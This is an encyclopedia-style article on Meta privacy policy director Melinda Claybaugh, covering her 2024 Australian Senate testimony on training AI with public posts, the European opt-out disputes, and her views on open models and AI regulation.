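# Melinda Claybaugh on AI regulation, privacy and Meta's use of public posts to train AI

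## Who Melinda Claybaugh is and why privacy law matters to Meta's AI

Melinda Claybaugh is a privacy policy director at Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. She speaks for the company on privacy and artificial intelligence (AI) before legislators and at international meetings. She is best known for confirming to an Australian Senate inquiry in September 2024 that Meta trains AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007. A post is public if its audience setting lets anyone see it.

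People in the European Union can tell Meta to leave their posts out of its AI training. Australians had no such right in 2024, and the dispute in Australia centered on that difference.

### Career and titles

Claybaugh came to Meta from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition. She spent 12 years there, according to *Melinda Claybaugh*, an undated speaker biography from the International Institute of Communications. She worked on enforcement cases about consumer privacy and data security, then moved to the agency's Office of International Affairs. There she represented the United States in privacy talks at the OECD, a policy forum of mostly wealthy democracies, and at APEC, a looser forum for the Pacific Rim. The talks covered common privacy frameworks and ways for data protection authorities to help each other enforce the law. An FTC notice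 about a San Francisco meeting of Asia-Pacific privacy authorities, including Australia's, lists her as the staff contact.

The biography says her team at Meta works towards the company's vision of "globally-consistent privacy laws" that protect people's data while enabling innovation. The team argues for or against particular bills and helps design policy for new or complicated problems. Privacy laws would be equally consistent whether every country adopted Europe's rules or every country settled on the same weaker ones.

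Sources give different titles for Claybaugh. She was Director of Privacy Policy at a 2024 meeting in Geneva, according to *AI Governance Day*, a report by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Press coverage of the Senate hearing called her Meta's "global privacy director", which is imprecise because Meta's *Erin Egan* identifies Egan, the Chief Privacy Officer for policy, as head of the global privacy and data policy team. In June 2025, Claybaugh spoke at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a UN-convened conference, in Lillestrøm, Norway. One moderator introduced her as "director of privacy policy", according to the transcript that accompanies Digital Watch's *Main Session 2* (2025). Another introduced her as "director of privacy and AI policy", according to the IGF's *Open Forum #30 High-level review of AI governance including the discussion* (2025). These introductions don't establish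 whether her formal title had changed or whether she still holds the post in late 2026.

### How a post becomes training data

Training data is the text, images and other material that an AI model learns from. Journalists and senators often called Meta's use of posts "scraping", which usually means automated bulk collection from the web. Meta does not need to scrape its users' posts, because they are already on its servers.

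Meta first selects the data it will use. The fullest public list comes from a 2025 judgment of the Higher Regional Court of Cologne on Meta's European plan, published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the German consumer organisation that brought the case. Meta intended to use profile pictures, comments, Marketplace reviews, activity in public groups and on Facebook pages, and photos, videos and audio from public Instagram accounts, along with their metadata. The court called all this first-party data and distinguished it from "flywheel" data, which consists of users' exchanges with Meta's own AI.

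Meta then filters the data, removes some identifying details, and breaks the posts into pieces that go into one large unstructured dataset. The Cologne judges described this dataset as only partly de-identified, and Meta did not dispute that it was processing personal data.

A language model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called model weights. To train it, software feeds it a fragment of text, compares its prediction of what comes next with the actual text, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the next prediction closer. The software repeats this across the whole dataset. A model can learn which words go with which images in a similar way, from captioned pictures. The main product of this work in 2024 and 2025 was Llama, Meta's family of language models. These are foundation models, large general-purpose models that many products can run on, including Meta's own chatbot.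 Llama is also an open model, meaning that Meta lets outsiders download the weights.

A user can keep a post out of training by deleting it or making it private before Meta assembles the dataset. After training, the model has no separate entry for the post that Meta could erase. The post has slightly changed many of the model's numerical weights, and those changes are mixed with the changes from all the other training data. Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) told users in *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) that current technology cannot remove the influence of training data from a model. Meta could train a new model without the post, but it could not recall copies of the old weights that other people had already downloaded.

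This is hard to reconcile with European law, which gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Malta's regulator, the IDPC, argued in *Meta to Use Facebook and Instagram Personal Data for AI Training* (2025) that the technical limit "fundamentally undermines" the right. How serious the conflict is depends partly on whether a trained model contains personal data. The Hamburg authority had argued in July 2024 that language models do not. But researchers have got models, including versions of Llama, to reproduce near-verbatim passages and personal contact details from their training data, which is evidence against that view. Paulina Jo Pesch, a German law professor who reviews this work in *AI hot mess* (2025), cautions that research on such memorisation is at an early stage and that most results do not carry over from one model to another. Pesch worries at least as much about models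 that learn someone's name and then invent false facts about that person.

### Consent, objection and the Australian gap

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), prohibits companies from processing personal data unless they have one of the legal bases it lists. One is consent, which a company must get before it processes the data. Another is "legitimate interests", which doesn't require consent. Instead, the company must have a lawful interest, need the data to pursue it, and be able to show that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh that interest. This assessment takes into account what those people could reasonably expect.

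A company that relies on legitimate interests must also let people object, under Article 21 of the GDPR. This is an opt-out, so the processing goes ahead unless the person acts. Meta chose this basis for AI training, while its critics wanted consent. Since most people never fill in a form, the choice of legal basis probably decides how much data Meta gets.

As of September 2024, Australian law gave users no matching right to object. In RMIT's *Facebook admits to data scraping Australian accounts, despite previous denials*, a set of expert comments from the week of the hearing, the information scientist Lisa Given explained that Europeans could file an objection because the GDPR required Meta to offer one, and that no Australian statute did. Given acknowledged that Facebook's terms of service might cover the use of posts for training, but doubted that many users knew. Australians could still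 keep their posts out of training by setting them to private, but they then lost their public audience, which Europeans who objected could keep.

The data is also hard to separate by country. Given's colleague Dana McKay pointed out that Australians' albums contain photographs of Europeans, and suggested that Meta might have breached European law by using them.

Brazil was stricter for a time. In July 2024, its data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' data. It lifted the order at the end of August, after Meta agreed to notify users and give them a simpler way to object. GZERO Media's *Your Facebook and Instagram posts are now AI-training data* covers both the Brazilian order and the Australian case.

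### The European pause and the return to training

Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), its lead privacy regulator in the EU, about its European plan in March 2024. It told users in late May and June, through notices of a new privacy policy that would take effect on 26 June. On 6 June noyb, a campaign group founded by the Austrian privacy activist Max Schrems, filed complaints in 11 countries, objecting that the policy was broad enough to cover non-public data too. Four days later Meta said it would use only public content and would leave out users under 18. It said it wanted its models to reflect Europeans' languages, cultures and history.

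According to HmbBfDI's *AI training with personal data on Instagram and Facebook* (2024), Thomas Fuchs, the Hamburg commissioner, urged German users with concerns to object before the deadline. He also noted that European regulators had not yet agreed whether legitimate interests could legally justify the plan.

Meta postponed the training after meeting the Irish regulator on 13 June. The regulator, the Data Protection Commission, welcomed the decision the next day in *The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (2024). Silicon Republic reported that Meta called the delay a "step backwards for European innovation". Britain's regulator, the ICO, had also asked Meta to pause, and thanked it for doing so in *Statement in response to Meta's plans to train generative AI* (2024). When Claybaugh appeared before the Australian senators that September, Meta had suspended its plan to use European users'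 posts but was still using Australians'.

During the pause, the Irish regulator sought a common European position. In September 2024 it asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, for a formal opinion. The board's opinion, adopted in December, set out general criteria for judging whether AI training complies with the GDPR and left decisions about particular companies to the national regulators. Meta revised its plan in response. On 14 April 2025 it announced that it would go ahead, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Meta is once again playing with fire in Europe* (2025), and set 27 May as the starting date.

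The changes in the meantime were mostly procedural. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), dated 21 May, credits Meta with clearer notices, a longer notice period, an easier objection form that worked inside the apps, more de-identification, and filters on the dataset and the model's output. Meta still relied on legitimate interests as its legal basis and still included public posts by default. The regulator let the training start without certifying the plan as lawful, and required Meta to report in October 2025 on how well the safeguards worked.

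The objection form works, within limits that the Hamburg authority described in its guidance of 27 May 2025. Users need give no reasons, and Meta confirms each objection. One objection covers all of a user's linked accounts, and confirmed objections from 2024 still count. But the form affects only future training, and only the objector's own accounts. If a friend posts a photo of someone who has objected, the friend's choice determines whether Meta can train on it. People without an account have a separate form that requires more detail and supporting documents. The authority also warned that users could not object to training on their conversations with Meta's chatbots. Meta seems to have changed this later, since the form that Pesch reproduced in September 2025 also covers "interactions with AI at Meta features".

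Verbraucherzentrale NRW had meanwhile asked the Cologne court for an urgent order against the training. It mainly argued that Meta had not shown that using people's posts was necessary and proportionate. Meta replied that it had no less intrusive alternative that would work as well, and that it needed local posts to teach its models regional habits. On 23 May the court sided with Meta. According to heise online's *Urgent decision*, the judges accepted that training requires large amounts of data that nobody can reliably anonymise in full. They gave weight to users having known of the plan since 2024 and being able to object, and they saw no need for separate consent.

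The EU's Digital Markets Act could also have forced Meta to ask for consent. It bars the largest platforms from combining personal data from separate services unless the user agrees, and Meta was putting Facebook and Instagram posts into one dataset. The court read "combine" narrowly, as linking data about the same person across services, which Meta was not doing. It conceded that some German legal scholars read the word more broadly. Because the proceedings were urgent, it could not refer the question to the European Court of Justice.

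Pesch finds the judgment badly reasoned and too deferential to the Irish regulator, whose one-page statement had appeared the night before the hearing and cited no provision of the GDPR. Pesch's account of the hearing comes from two people who attended, one of them from the plaintiff's side. According to them, the Hamburg commissioner gave up his earlier view that language models contain no personal data and announced urgent action against Meta, which he abandoned after the ruling. His doubts seem to have concerned older posts, since heise online reported that he thought training on material from after mid-2024 was legally possible. That distinction makes sense under the GDPR, because someone posting in 2025 could have known about AI training, unlike someone posting in 2010. Despite criticizing the judgment, Pesch grants that by announcing its plans and letting users object, Meta gave them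 "a level of user agency currently unmatched by its rivals".

Training began on 27 May 2025. A Dutch foundation, SOMI, tried to stop it through another German court, in Schleswig-Holstein. That court dismissed the application on 12 August because the matter was not urgent enough, without ruling on whether the training was legal. The Cologne court did consider legality, but only in a summary review limited to first-party data, and the parties can still bring a full case. It is unclear whether any court had decided such a case by late 2026, or how the Irish regulator assessed Meta's October report.

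## The 2024 Australian Senate hearing on training AI with public posts

In March 2024 the Australian Senate set up a select committee on "adopting artificial intelligence" to study what the technology would mean for the country. The committee had already questioned Amazon, Google and Microsoft when it called Meta to its sixth public hearing, in Canberra on 11 September. Claybaugh gave evidence with Simon Milner, Meta's vice president of public policy for the Asia-Pacific region. Tony Sheldon, a senator from the governing Labor Party, chaired the hearing.

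The day before, the government had promised to ban children from social media, and it was about to introduce long-delayed changes to the Privacy Act, so the senators were asking about laws they expected to vote on soon. According to Muscat (2024), in *Meta admits to collecting Australians’ data*, Claybaugh opened by saying that AI had been fundamental to Meta's services since Facebook introduced its news feed in 2006, and that the company was now building generative models, partly by releasing them openly.

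### "We have not done that"

Sheldon asked if Meta had fed its AI products with Australians' posts from as far back as 2007. Claybaugh replied "we have not done that", according to *Facebook admits to scraping every Australian adult user's public photos and posts* (Evans, 2024), a report for the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster.

David Shoebridge, a Greens senator, told Claybaugh that Meta had "just decided" to scrape all the photos and text "from every public post on Instagram or Facebook" since 2007, unless users had "consciously set those posts to private". "That's the reality, isn't it?" he asked. Claybaugh answered, "Correct."

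If Evans reports Sheldon's question accurately, Claybaugh's first answer was false, because Meta had used public posts from 2007 onwards. But Evans paraphrased the question, and whether the answer was false depends on the exact wording. Evans also writes that Claybaugh rejected a claim about the data of all Australians. Denying that claim would have been accurate, because Meta left out private posts and the accounts of under-18s. Claybaugh may also have thought Sheldon was asking whether Meta had been training AI since 2007, a mistake several reporters later made.

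The South Western Times' *Meta executives confirm tech giant scraping public data since 2007* gives a slightly different sequence, in which Claybaugh first denied that Meta took photos and text from people's profiles, then clarified that it did if the user had made them public. "We are using public data from our product and services," she said. In both accounts, she corrected a denial that was at least too broad.

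There is little evidence that she meant to hide the practice. Information Age's *Meta grilled over Australian posts used to train AI* (2024) pointed out that Meta had said in 2023 it was training generative AI on publicly shared Facebook and Instagram posts, including photos and text. A false denial would have contradicted that published statement.

Claybaugh probably conceded slightly too much when she answered "Correct". Shoebridge had said "all" and "every", but she went on to explain that Meta excluded public posts from under-18s' accounts, and she said it also filtered the data to remove personal information. Instagram launched in 2010, so none of its posts could date from 2007. She also did not challenge the loose word "scrape".

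Some coverage then mistook 2007, the date of the oldest posts, for the year training began. Muscat wrote that Meta had been feeding posts into its AI training models since 2007, and the South Western Times made a similar claim in its headline. Meta's 2023 statement shows that training on posts had begun by that year, but not exactly when. Some reports from June 2024 were therefore also wrong to say that Meta was only about to start using Australians' posts.

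### Why Australians had no opt-out

Sheldon said he wanted Australians to have the choice that Meta offered Europeans, and asked why they did not have it. Claybaugh said the European option responded to a "specific legal framework" (Buckley, *Meta execs face call for EU-style AI opt out for Australians*). Shoebridge then asked whether the difference was that European lawmakers had set higher privacy standards in the GDPR and Meta was complying, or trying to comply, with them. Claybaugh replied, "That's correct."

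Claybaugh told the senators that she could not say whether Meta would offer an equivalent option in Australia in the future, but that it was "not happening now." She also said Meta would comply if Australian lawmakers adopted Europe's privacy controls.

Claybaugh avoided presenting the European opt-out as a settled legal duty. She said there was "an ongoing legal question" about how existing privacy law applied to AI training, and that Meta had paused the launch of its AI products in Europe because of the uncertainty. That was a fair description at the time. It also meant that Meta had suspended the training Europeans could object to, but was still training on Australians' posts without giving them a way to object.

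Uncertainty about European law does not explain why Meta could not offer Australians the same form voluntarily. Claybaugh did not argue that Australian law prevented this or that it was technically difficult. Brookes, in *Meta admits scraping Australian users' posts to train AI*, reported more bluntly that Australians had no blanket opt-out because no law required one.

Lazzaro (2024), in Fortune's *Australian lawmakers force Meta to admit only regulation will force it to ...*, treats this as an admission that Meta puts privacy first only under legal pressure. The evidence supports that conclusion about the opt-out, but less clearly about Meta's privacy practices in general, since the company excluded under-18s' accounts in Australia too, apparently without a legal order.

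A Meta spokesperson told Lazzaro that people could delete personal information from their chats with Meta AI, and that "depending on where people live" they could object to the use of their information for training. The deletion tool did not cover Australians' old Facebook posts, and the senators had complained that the option to object depended on local law.

### Children's photos and teenagers' old posts

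Claybaugh told the committee that Meta was "not using data from accounts of under 18-year-olds", as quoted in InDaily Queensland's *Facebook, Instagram admit they’ve been stealing Aussie content to ‘train AI tools’* (2024). When Sheldon asked about public photos of his children on his own account, she acknowledged that Meta would use them. The exclusion depended on the account holder's age, so it did not protect a child in a parent's public photo.

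Claybaugh could not say whether Meta also excluded posts that adults had made before they turned 18. This could affect many people. Someone who joined Facebook at 13 in 2007 was about 30 at the time of the hearing and might have had five years of public posts from before they turned 18. Meta has the date of each post and the birth date the user entered, so it should be able to identify these posts.

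Shoebridge gave the example of an Australian mother who posts a picture of her child to celebrate a milestone. "That mum didn't give Meta permission to learn from her child," he said. Claybaugh replied that Meta had a "layered approach" to reducing the risks, and that personal data "cannot be spit out of the generative AI product" or associated with a particular person.

That assurance was too strong, since researchers have extracted personal details from language models. It also did not address Shoebridge's point about permission, which would apply even if no model reproduced the photo. When he pressed her on the ethics of the practice, Claybaugh said that whether it was a problem was "a subjective determination".

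### The privacy policy

Meta's representatives pointed to the company's privacy policy, which described the AI training, but they accepted that users were not reading it. Sheldon said that "very few people" would take the time to read it, so most would not know that Meta was using their family photos.

Most reports put the policy at 20,000 words. In *Privacy law calls as Meta admits farming Aussie photos*, a report for the news agency AAP, Dudley-Nicholson writes that Milner conceded a policy of that length was onerous for users. IBTimes Australia gives 25,000 words and attributes the admission to Claybaugh. The lower figure is more credible because Brookes also reports it, and because the IBTimes article repeats the mistake about training since 2007 and credits Shoebridge with remarks that Brookes attributes to Sheldon.

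Even 20,000 words would take about 80 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The committee later cited a study that estimated an Australian would need 46 hours a month to read every privacy policy they came across.

Milner argued that asking for permission first would be worse. He said "a kind of compulsory opt-in at all times" would be "extremely annoying for most people across the internet", and that Meta knew this "for a fact". Many people do find consent requests tiresome, but Sheldon had asked for the European option, an opt-out, which doesn't interrupt people who are content to let the training go ahead.

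### Questions that Meta answered in writing

Shoebridge asked how CrowdTangle had worked and why Meta had shut down the tool, which had helped researchers follow misinformation on Facebook and Instagram. Milner took the question "on notice", agreeing to answer it later in writing. Milner also declined to comment on Meta's alleged use of Books3, a dataset that included pirated Australian novels.

Meta later sent three sets of written answers, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Additional Documents*:

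| Questions from | Date attached to the questions | Date received |
|---|---|---|
| Shoebridge, Lisa Darmanin, James McGrath and Varun Ghosh | 16 August 2024 | 18 September 2024 |
| David Pocock | 12 September 2024 | 18 September 2024 |
| Sheldon | 27 September 2024 | 24 October 2024 |

The August date is probably a clerical error, since the list describes the first set as answers to questions from a public hearing, and Meta gave evidence in September. Shoebridge's questions about CrowdTangle probably belong to that set.

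Sheldon asked about the training data in the most depth. Meta confirmed in its reply that it had trained AI on Facebook and Instagram content published since 2007 and set to public. The committee summarised the rest of the reply in *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, a chapter of its final report, and complained about how much Meta had left unanswered.

Meta did not say whether it had also used content from Messenger and WhatsApp, its private messaging services, though it could easily have given the committee a plain written denial. Its silence does not show that it trained on private messages. Claybaugh had repeatedly described the data as public, and Meta had told Europeans in June that it would use only public content.

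Meta also did not say whether it used posts that people had written as children, so Claybaugh's uncertainty on this point remained unresolved six weeks later. The committee listed children's photos on adults' accounts as another unanswered question. Meta's written reply did not answer it, but Claybaugh had told Sheldon at the hearing that Meta would use such photos.

Meta told the committee that owners of other websites could keep its software out with robots.txt, a file that asks automated collectors to stay away from all or part of a site. This let them refuse collection while keeping their pages public. Australian Facebook users do not control Facebook's robots.txt file and had no equivalent option for their public posts.

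Sheldon also asked whether Meta trained on copyrighted work without permission or payment. Meta replied that the scale of the data made it "infeasible" to document and disclose individual items, and that it was "impossible to definitively know" whether specific publicly available material was under copyright. The Parliament of Australia's *Impacts of AI on industry, business and workers*, another chapter of the report, presents this answer alongside US lawsuits over a database of more than 200,000 pirated books. The difficulty of checking every item may explain why Meta cannot list all the copyrighted works it has used, but not why it could not say whether it had used a particular database, which was roughly what Milner had declined to discuss.

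### Whether a public setting amounts to permission

Meta's defence is that users chose who could see their posts. People who wanted a smaller audience could choose one, and Meta does not train on private posts. Training a model on a post also does not by itself show the post to new readers.

Both witnesses also said that the models needed the material. Milner said that "a rich corpus of Australian data" was needed to provide good services to Australians, and that models trained on it would better reflect the diversity of Australian society. Claybaugh said that Meta was "not just about hoarding data" and that a large, representative dataset helped to avoid bias. She added that other people could build on the resulting tools.

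This is a reasonable argument for including Australian posts, but it does not show that Meta needed posts from Australians who would have refused. If many people objected, the remaining data might be less representative, but Meta already accepts a skewed sample by leaving out everyone who posts privately. It was also prepared to offer an opt-out in Europe, where it made much the same argument about local language and culture.

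Making a post public is a weaker basis for permission than it looks, because the user is deciding who may see the post, not whether Meta may use it to build a commercial product. People posting in 2007 had no practical way to consider that second question. When asked whether those users could have knowingly consented, Claybaugh replied, "I can't speak to what people did or did not know." Sheldon asked again in writing, and Meta did not answer the question. He said after the hearing that Meta "must think we're mugs" if it expected people to believe that a family photo uploaded in 2007 came with consent to AI training 17 years later.

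Lazzaro allowed that Meta's terms may still give it legal permission, but argued that permission buried in terms and conditions is nowhere near "explicit or real consent". The information scientist Lisa Given said in the comments RMIT published on the day that people may not understand what it means to train a language model on the structure of their sentences, or an image generator on their photos and captions. If so, a shorter and clearer policy would only partly help.

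The objection that users could not have foreseen the training is strongest for old posts. An Australian who posted publicly after the hearing had much better warning than someone who posted in 2007. But even well-informed users had to either accept the training or give up their public audience. For a small business or a local campaigner, making every post private could defeat the purpose of having an account.

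Meta's defence is harder to apply to photos of other people, because the person who made the photo public is not the person in it. A parent may reasonably decide on a child's behalf to make a photo public without also deciding to supply it for AI training. Adults whose friends post photos of them are in a similar position. The European opt-out would not fully solve this, since an objection covers only the objector's own account.

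Claybaugh acknowledged that making a post private now would keep it out of future training but would not undo its past use. Australians who first learned of the practice from the hearing therefore could not withdraw their posts from training that had already taken place.

Dana McKay, Given's colleague at RMIT, said social media companies had followed a precedent set by search companies, which treated online information as free to collect. Site owners had accepted this, she said, because search brought them exposure. She doubted that Australians, who had not known about Meta's training, had received anything comparable from it. Milner would answer that they get models that work better for Australia. That is a real benefit if it materialises, but people who kept their posts private get it too, so it is hard to regard as compensation for the use of a particular person's photos.

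These objections make a good case that a public setting is not informed consent, particularly for older posts and for people who appear in others' photos, but they do not establish that Meta broke Australian law. InDaily Queensland accused the company of "stealing" in its headline, while the senators' remarks were more conditional. "If our privacy laws allow this, they need to be changed," Sheldon said. Shoebridge blamed the government for failing to pass laws like Europe's, and Pocock suggested using the coming Privacy Act changes to stop technology companies from taking people's data without consent. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, the national privacy regulator, had told Information Age in June that it had asked Meta for a meeting about its AI products and their privacy safeguards.

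## Her case for open models and against broad new AI rules

On 29 May 2024, three months before the Senate hearing, Claybaugh defended Meta's practice of letting outsiders download its AI models. She was speaking at the ITU's AI Governance Day in Geneva, on a panel about whether companies should share large language models or keep them proprietary. Meta had released Llama 3 the month before.

A company that keeps its model closed runs it on its own servers and answers requests over the internet, so it can watch for abuse, block a customer or change the model quickly. It gives up that control if it publishes the weights, because outsiders can then run the model privately and retrain it on their own data.

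### Openness as a spectrum

Claybaugh told the panel that openness was "a real spectrum" and that arguing over open versus closed was a distraction. She said Meta released its models' weights but not its training data, while other companies made different choices. According to Digital Watch's *To share or not to share* (2024), which includes a machine-made transcript, she also said that Meta could not promise to open every future model and would weigh the risks and its business interests each time. She suggested that a company might give a model to researchers first and release it more widely once they had tested it. The ITU's report of the day confirms her remarks about the spectrum and the training data.

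Meta had taken the same position in March 2024, in a filing to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency that was studying models with public weights. The filing gave examples of what the company had held back. Meta had published only a demo and a research paper for Audiobox, a model that generates speech and other sound, because people could use such tools to impersonate someone's voice. It had not openly released a model that decodes images from brain activity. Meta also cited estimates that training a leading language model would soon cost more than $1 billion, and said that giving a model away might not always make business sense.

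Meta said it withheld training data mainly because the data could expose personal information. It added that developers don't need the original data to adapt a model. Both points are reasonable, but people who can't see the data can't check whose posts, photos or books are in it. Chris Albon of the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, described much greater openness on the same panel. Wikimedia ran more than 400 machine learning models, and outsiders could read the training code, evaluations and internal documentation for all of them.

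Jim Zemlin, who heads the Linux Foundation, which hosts shared software projects, said that nobody had a good definition of an open language model and that specialists got upset when people called one "open source". Claybaugh's spectrum fairly describes that confusion. It also lets Meta call a model open while deciding for itself how much to open.

Her main argument for openness was cost. A developer who starts from Llama does not have to pay to train a model from scratch, and can adapt Llama to needs that a large company would ignore. She mentioned a Korean company's maths tutor, built on Llama to match the national curriculum, and a tool that gave women in India information about their children's health. She gave no figures on how well these tools worked. Meta was also giving grants to developers with promising ideas.

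### Who should carry the duties

Zemlin wanted governments to leave the developers of open models alone and put the regulatory burden "downstream", on the businesses that use them. He compared AI to aviation, where jets and air traffic control run on open-source software but the airline industry carries the regulatory burden. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because regulators also certify an aircraft before any airline may fly it, so manufacturers have duties too. An airline is also a licensed business that a regulator can ground, whereas someone who downloads a model to commit fraud may be impossible to find.

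Claybaugh agreed with Zemlin only in part. She wanted lawmakers to look at the whole AI value chain, from a model's developer to those who build on it, deploy it and use it. She thought each should have the duties it can carry out, and she would not put them "only on the downstream folks". For example, a hospital that deploys a chatbot knows its patients, but only the original developer can filter the original training data. She was discouraged that governments had tended to regulate open and closed AI alike.

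In its filing, Meta had taken a position closer to Zemlin's. It wanted policy to divide responsibility along the value chain "with a focus on end-use", and it argued against binding rules on the technology itself until common standards had matured. But it also asked for a federal AI law so that companies would not face different rules in each state.

Isabella Hampton spoke for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology. She called open source "a tool" for making AI transparent, competitive and safe, and said it had worked well so far. But companies were putting enormous resources into stronger models while methods for managing the risks were still immature. She wanted better ways to evaluate a model's capabilities and its effects on society, followed by a separate decision on each model. If a model was too risky to open, governments and funders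 could pursue the same goals by other means, such as giving safety researchers access to public computing power. (The machine transcript prints this last answer as part of Claybaugh's, so it can look like Meta's proposal.)

Hampton and Claybaugh both rejected a fixed rule, but Claybaugh considered business reasons as well as the risks. A company that weighs the two privately may release a model that an outside evaluator would have held back, or keep a harmless one closed to protect its sales.

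### "No lack of governance"

Claybaugh discussed regulation more broadly at the main session of the Internet Governance Forum in Lillestrøm on 25 June 2025. A moderator listed AI principles and laws from the OECD, UNESCO, the G7, the EU and others, and called the landscape "blooming" but fragmented. Claybaugh replied that there was "no lack of governance in this space", according to the machine transcript published by Digital Watch. Digital Watch's *AI governance debated at IGF 2025* (2025) also quotes her as saying "we're at an inflection point".

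She argued that governments and scientists still disagreed about what risks AI posed and how to measure them. She said that the EU had legislated very fast and that its key policymakers now broadly agreed they might have gone too far. She thought international discussions had focused on the dangers of the most advanced models and neglected their benefits. Many of the harms people feared, such as misinformation and harm to children, predated generative AI, and laws and policies already existed to deal with them.

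She said governments should therefore check whether their laws on copyright, data use, misinformation and safety still worked, "rather than seeking to regulate the technology". Magid (2025), who attended the forum, quotes her in *UN Internet Governance Forum Tackles AI Regulation* as warning against "rushing to regulate" it, which is a milder objection. The transcript is probably closer to her actual words, because Magid seems to have tidied the quotation.

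Starting from existing law makes sense, because regulators can enforce it immediately and new rules may duplicate it. But reviewing current laws can also reveal gaps, such as Australians' lack of a right to object to AI training. Her approach would then lead to a new law anyway, though a privacy law rather than an AI law.

Claybaugh accepted more AI-specific regulation than her opening remarks suggested. She said there should be extra requirements, such as human involvement or an explanation of the decision, when AI helps decide who gets a job or qualifies for a service. The EU's AI Act treats those uses as high-risk. She also supported risk assessments that were "objective and transparent and auditable in some fashion". She said data protection law already worked this way and the AI Act proposed essentially the same structure.

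At a second session the next day, she asked governments to connect the frameworks they already had. According to the IGF's published captions, she said a company that offers the same technology worldwide has trouble when every country regulates it differently. She suggested policy toolkits for countries that wanted to adopt AI, a shared library of tests and benchmarks, and continued scientific work through the United Nations.

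Juha Heikkilä, an adviser at the European Commission, agreed that there were too many overlapping initiatives. But he argued that the AI Act reduced fragmentation, because EU countries would otherwise have passed their own laws. He also said that the Act regulated certain uses of AI, not the technology, and left 80 to 85 percent of AI systems unaffected. This description is incomplete, because the Act also places duties on the developers of general-purpose models such as Llama, whatever people use them for. Claybaugh's complaint about regulating the technology has some merit when applied to that part of the law.

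Her claim that talk of AI's risks had crowded out talk of its benefits is harder to support. Lucia Russo of the OECD told the same session that 20 companies had just reported on their AI practices under the G7's Hiroshima process, and that the reporting form had a chapter on using AI to advance human and global interests.

### Jhalak Kakkar's objections

Jhalak Kakkar, who directs the Centre for Communication Governance in New Delhi, challenged Claybaugh at the main session. Kakkar said that talk of moving on from risk to innovation created a "false sense of dichotomy", since countries could pursue innovation and governance together. Not knowing the risks, she argued, was a reason to start looking for them through impact assessments, audits and sandboxes (supervised trials of new technology). Governments could keep these measures light at first, but if they waited, harmful designs might become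 too well established to change.

When the co-moderator, Guilherme Canela of UNESCO, put the objection to Claybaugh, she said she agreed with it, "to be provocative". She wanted people to discuss risks and benefits together. But she added that there was no global consensus that advanced generative AI was inherently dangerous, and that anyone proposing rules should specify the harm they wanted to prevent.

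Kakkar then questioned how far existing laws could reach. She agreed that governments should check whether those laws were fit for purpose, but pointed out that competition law had worked badly for internet platforms, which were free to use and grew more valuable with every new user. She saw a similar problem with copyright. The "fair use" exception was meant to give ordinary people access to knowledge, she said, but large companies were now relying on it to train their models.

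She also argued that a list of known harms would always be incomplete. Fifteen years earlier, she said, few people had imagined what social media would do to children's mental health. This is a serious problem for Claybaugh's request that regulators name the harms they want to avoid, because some harms become visible only after millions of people have used a product. A broad assessment of how a system affects people is more likely to catch them early.

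Kakkar welcomed companies' spending on human rights and safety teams but did not think it could replace outside regulators. She said companies in many industries had regulated themselves poorly over the past 150 years and very often did not disclose harms they could see.

The discussion moved on before Claybaugh could respond to these last two points. Her later support for auditable risk assessments partly answers the point about self-regulation, since an auditor can find what a company has left out. How well that works depends on who the auditor is and what the company has to show them, and she said only that "some set of external parties" should be able to see the results.

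An audience member from R3D, a Mexican digital rights group, accused Meta of moving data centers to new communities after public opposition in the Netherlands, without assessing the effects on the environment or human rights. Claybaugh said she could not speak about how Meta chose its sites. As a privacy specialist, she may simply not have known, but the exchange shows why outsiders want assessments they can read for themselves.

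### What the developer of an open model cannot see

Canela had suggested that governments could get around the disagreement over risks by requiring each company to publish what it regarded as a risk and what it was doing about it. They did not have to make companies accept an official list, he said.

Claybaugh answered as a developer of open models, saying that Meta tests and releases its model, and other people then add their own data and build their own products. "We don't know how people are going to use it," she said, and "we can't see that." Rules for open and closed models might therefore have to differ.

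This is a good argument for giving duties to the businesses that build on Llama. Meta cannot test a medical chatbot that it does not know exists. It would be unfair to hold Meta responsible for every change others make to the model, or to let the companies that make those changes blame Meta for everything.

It does not answer Canela's proposal, though. Meta can publish its own assessment before release without knowing who will download the model. Checks before release also matter more for an open model because Meta cannot supervise it afterwards, whereas the developer of a closed model can release it cautiously, see what goes wrong and fix it. Meta acknowledged in its 2024 filing that it knew of no technical way to regain control of published weights that determined, capable people could not get around. It said it focused on assessment before release "for this reason".

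Meta's licence for Llama 2 banned harmful uses, but a licence does little to stop people the company cannot see. The filing also conceded that a skilled developer with the model's code could remove its built-in safeguards. Claybaugh's own principle that each party should do what is within its control also suggests that Meta should not rely on the licence alone, since it controls the training, the tests and the decision to release.

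Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, sets out a procedure for the most extreme cases, covering cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. In it, Meta says it will not release a model that would significantly help someone cause a catastrophe unless it can first reduce the risk, and will stop developing one that would uniquely enable such an attack. Claybaugh cited the framework twice in Lillestrøm. It commits Meta to stricter checks than a promise of openness would suggest, but Meta sets the thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them. The framework also does not cover the gradual effects on individuals and society that worried Kakkar.

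Meta's best reply to demands for stricter checks is that regulators should count only the danger a model adds. In its filing, Meta gave the example of phishing emails, which criminals could write long before language models existed. It also pointed out that thieves or careless employees can leak a closed model's weights before the public has had a chance to study its weaknesses. These arguments weaken the case for banning open releases, but checks are still needed because someone has to test a model to find out how much danger it adds.

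### Europe's code of practice and the AI Act's timetable

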